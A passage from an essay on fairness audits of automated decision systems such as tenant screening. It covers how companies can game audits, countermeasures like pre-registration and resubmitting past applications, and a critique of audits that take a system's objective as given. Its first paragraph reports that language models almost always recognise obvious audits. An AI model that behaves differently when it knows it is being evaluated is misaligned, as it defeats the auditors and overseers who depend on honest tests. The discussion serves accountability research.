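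A company can also try several auditors and publish the most favourable report, or give an auditor different answers from those it gives real applicants. Language models add a further difficulty because they can recognise an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models almost always did so when the audit was obvious.

These problems call for tighter rules on who controls the data. The deployer should register the period, groups and measures before anyone sees the results, and the auditor should draw the sample from the complete log. To catch false answers, the auditor can resubmit past applications and compare the answers with the recommendations in the log. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies auditors who already know the correct outcome for some records. A vendor that changes its answers to hide a gap tends to get more of those records wrong. The paper's experiments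 measure how much unfairness a company could hide before the auditor noticed, so the method limits cheating but doesn't rule it out. A test based on betting prevents an auditor from testing repeatedly until a false alarm appears, but a company could still end the test just before a real alarm.

### Who set the system's purpose

Even an honest audit is open to another criticism. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an auditor who takes a system's objective as given "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this bias laundering. Someone makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and the public receives it with an auditor's approval. Their main example is the health care model that predicted cost instead of illness.

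They propose that every important audit answer four questions:

1. Who defined the problem, what alternatives did they consider, and what would happen without AI?
2. Who controls the data and the model, and can the deployer change vendor?
3. Who benefits, and who bears the errors and the cost of appeals?
4. Who can challenge a decision or the system's objective?

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that a system's objective is already a policy choice, and that treating it as a technical specification only protects it from scrutiny. This is their reply to the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to legislators and courts, though they agree that auditors should not make policy decisions. The reply is convincing as an argument for disclosure. A landlord can easily state that the vendor chose to predict eviction filings, that nobody considered using missed rent instead, and that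 applicants cannot appeal.

An auditor may not be able to do much with the answers, because the four questions have no pass mark and an auditor paid by the landlord has little reason to say that the landlord should not use a score at all. Like the ACLU, Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to have a say before deployment, which would involve people with more reason than the auditor to object. In housing, the company could show tenant groups the proposed outcome and cut-off before it signs the contract, and publish their objections with the audit.
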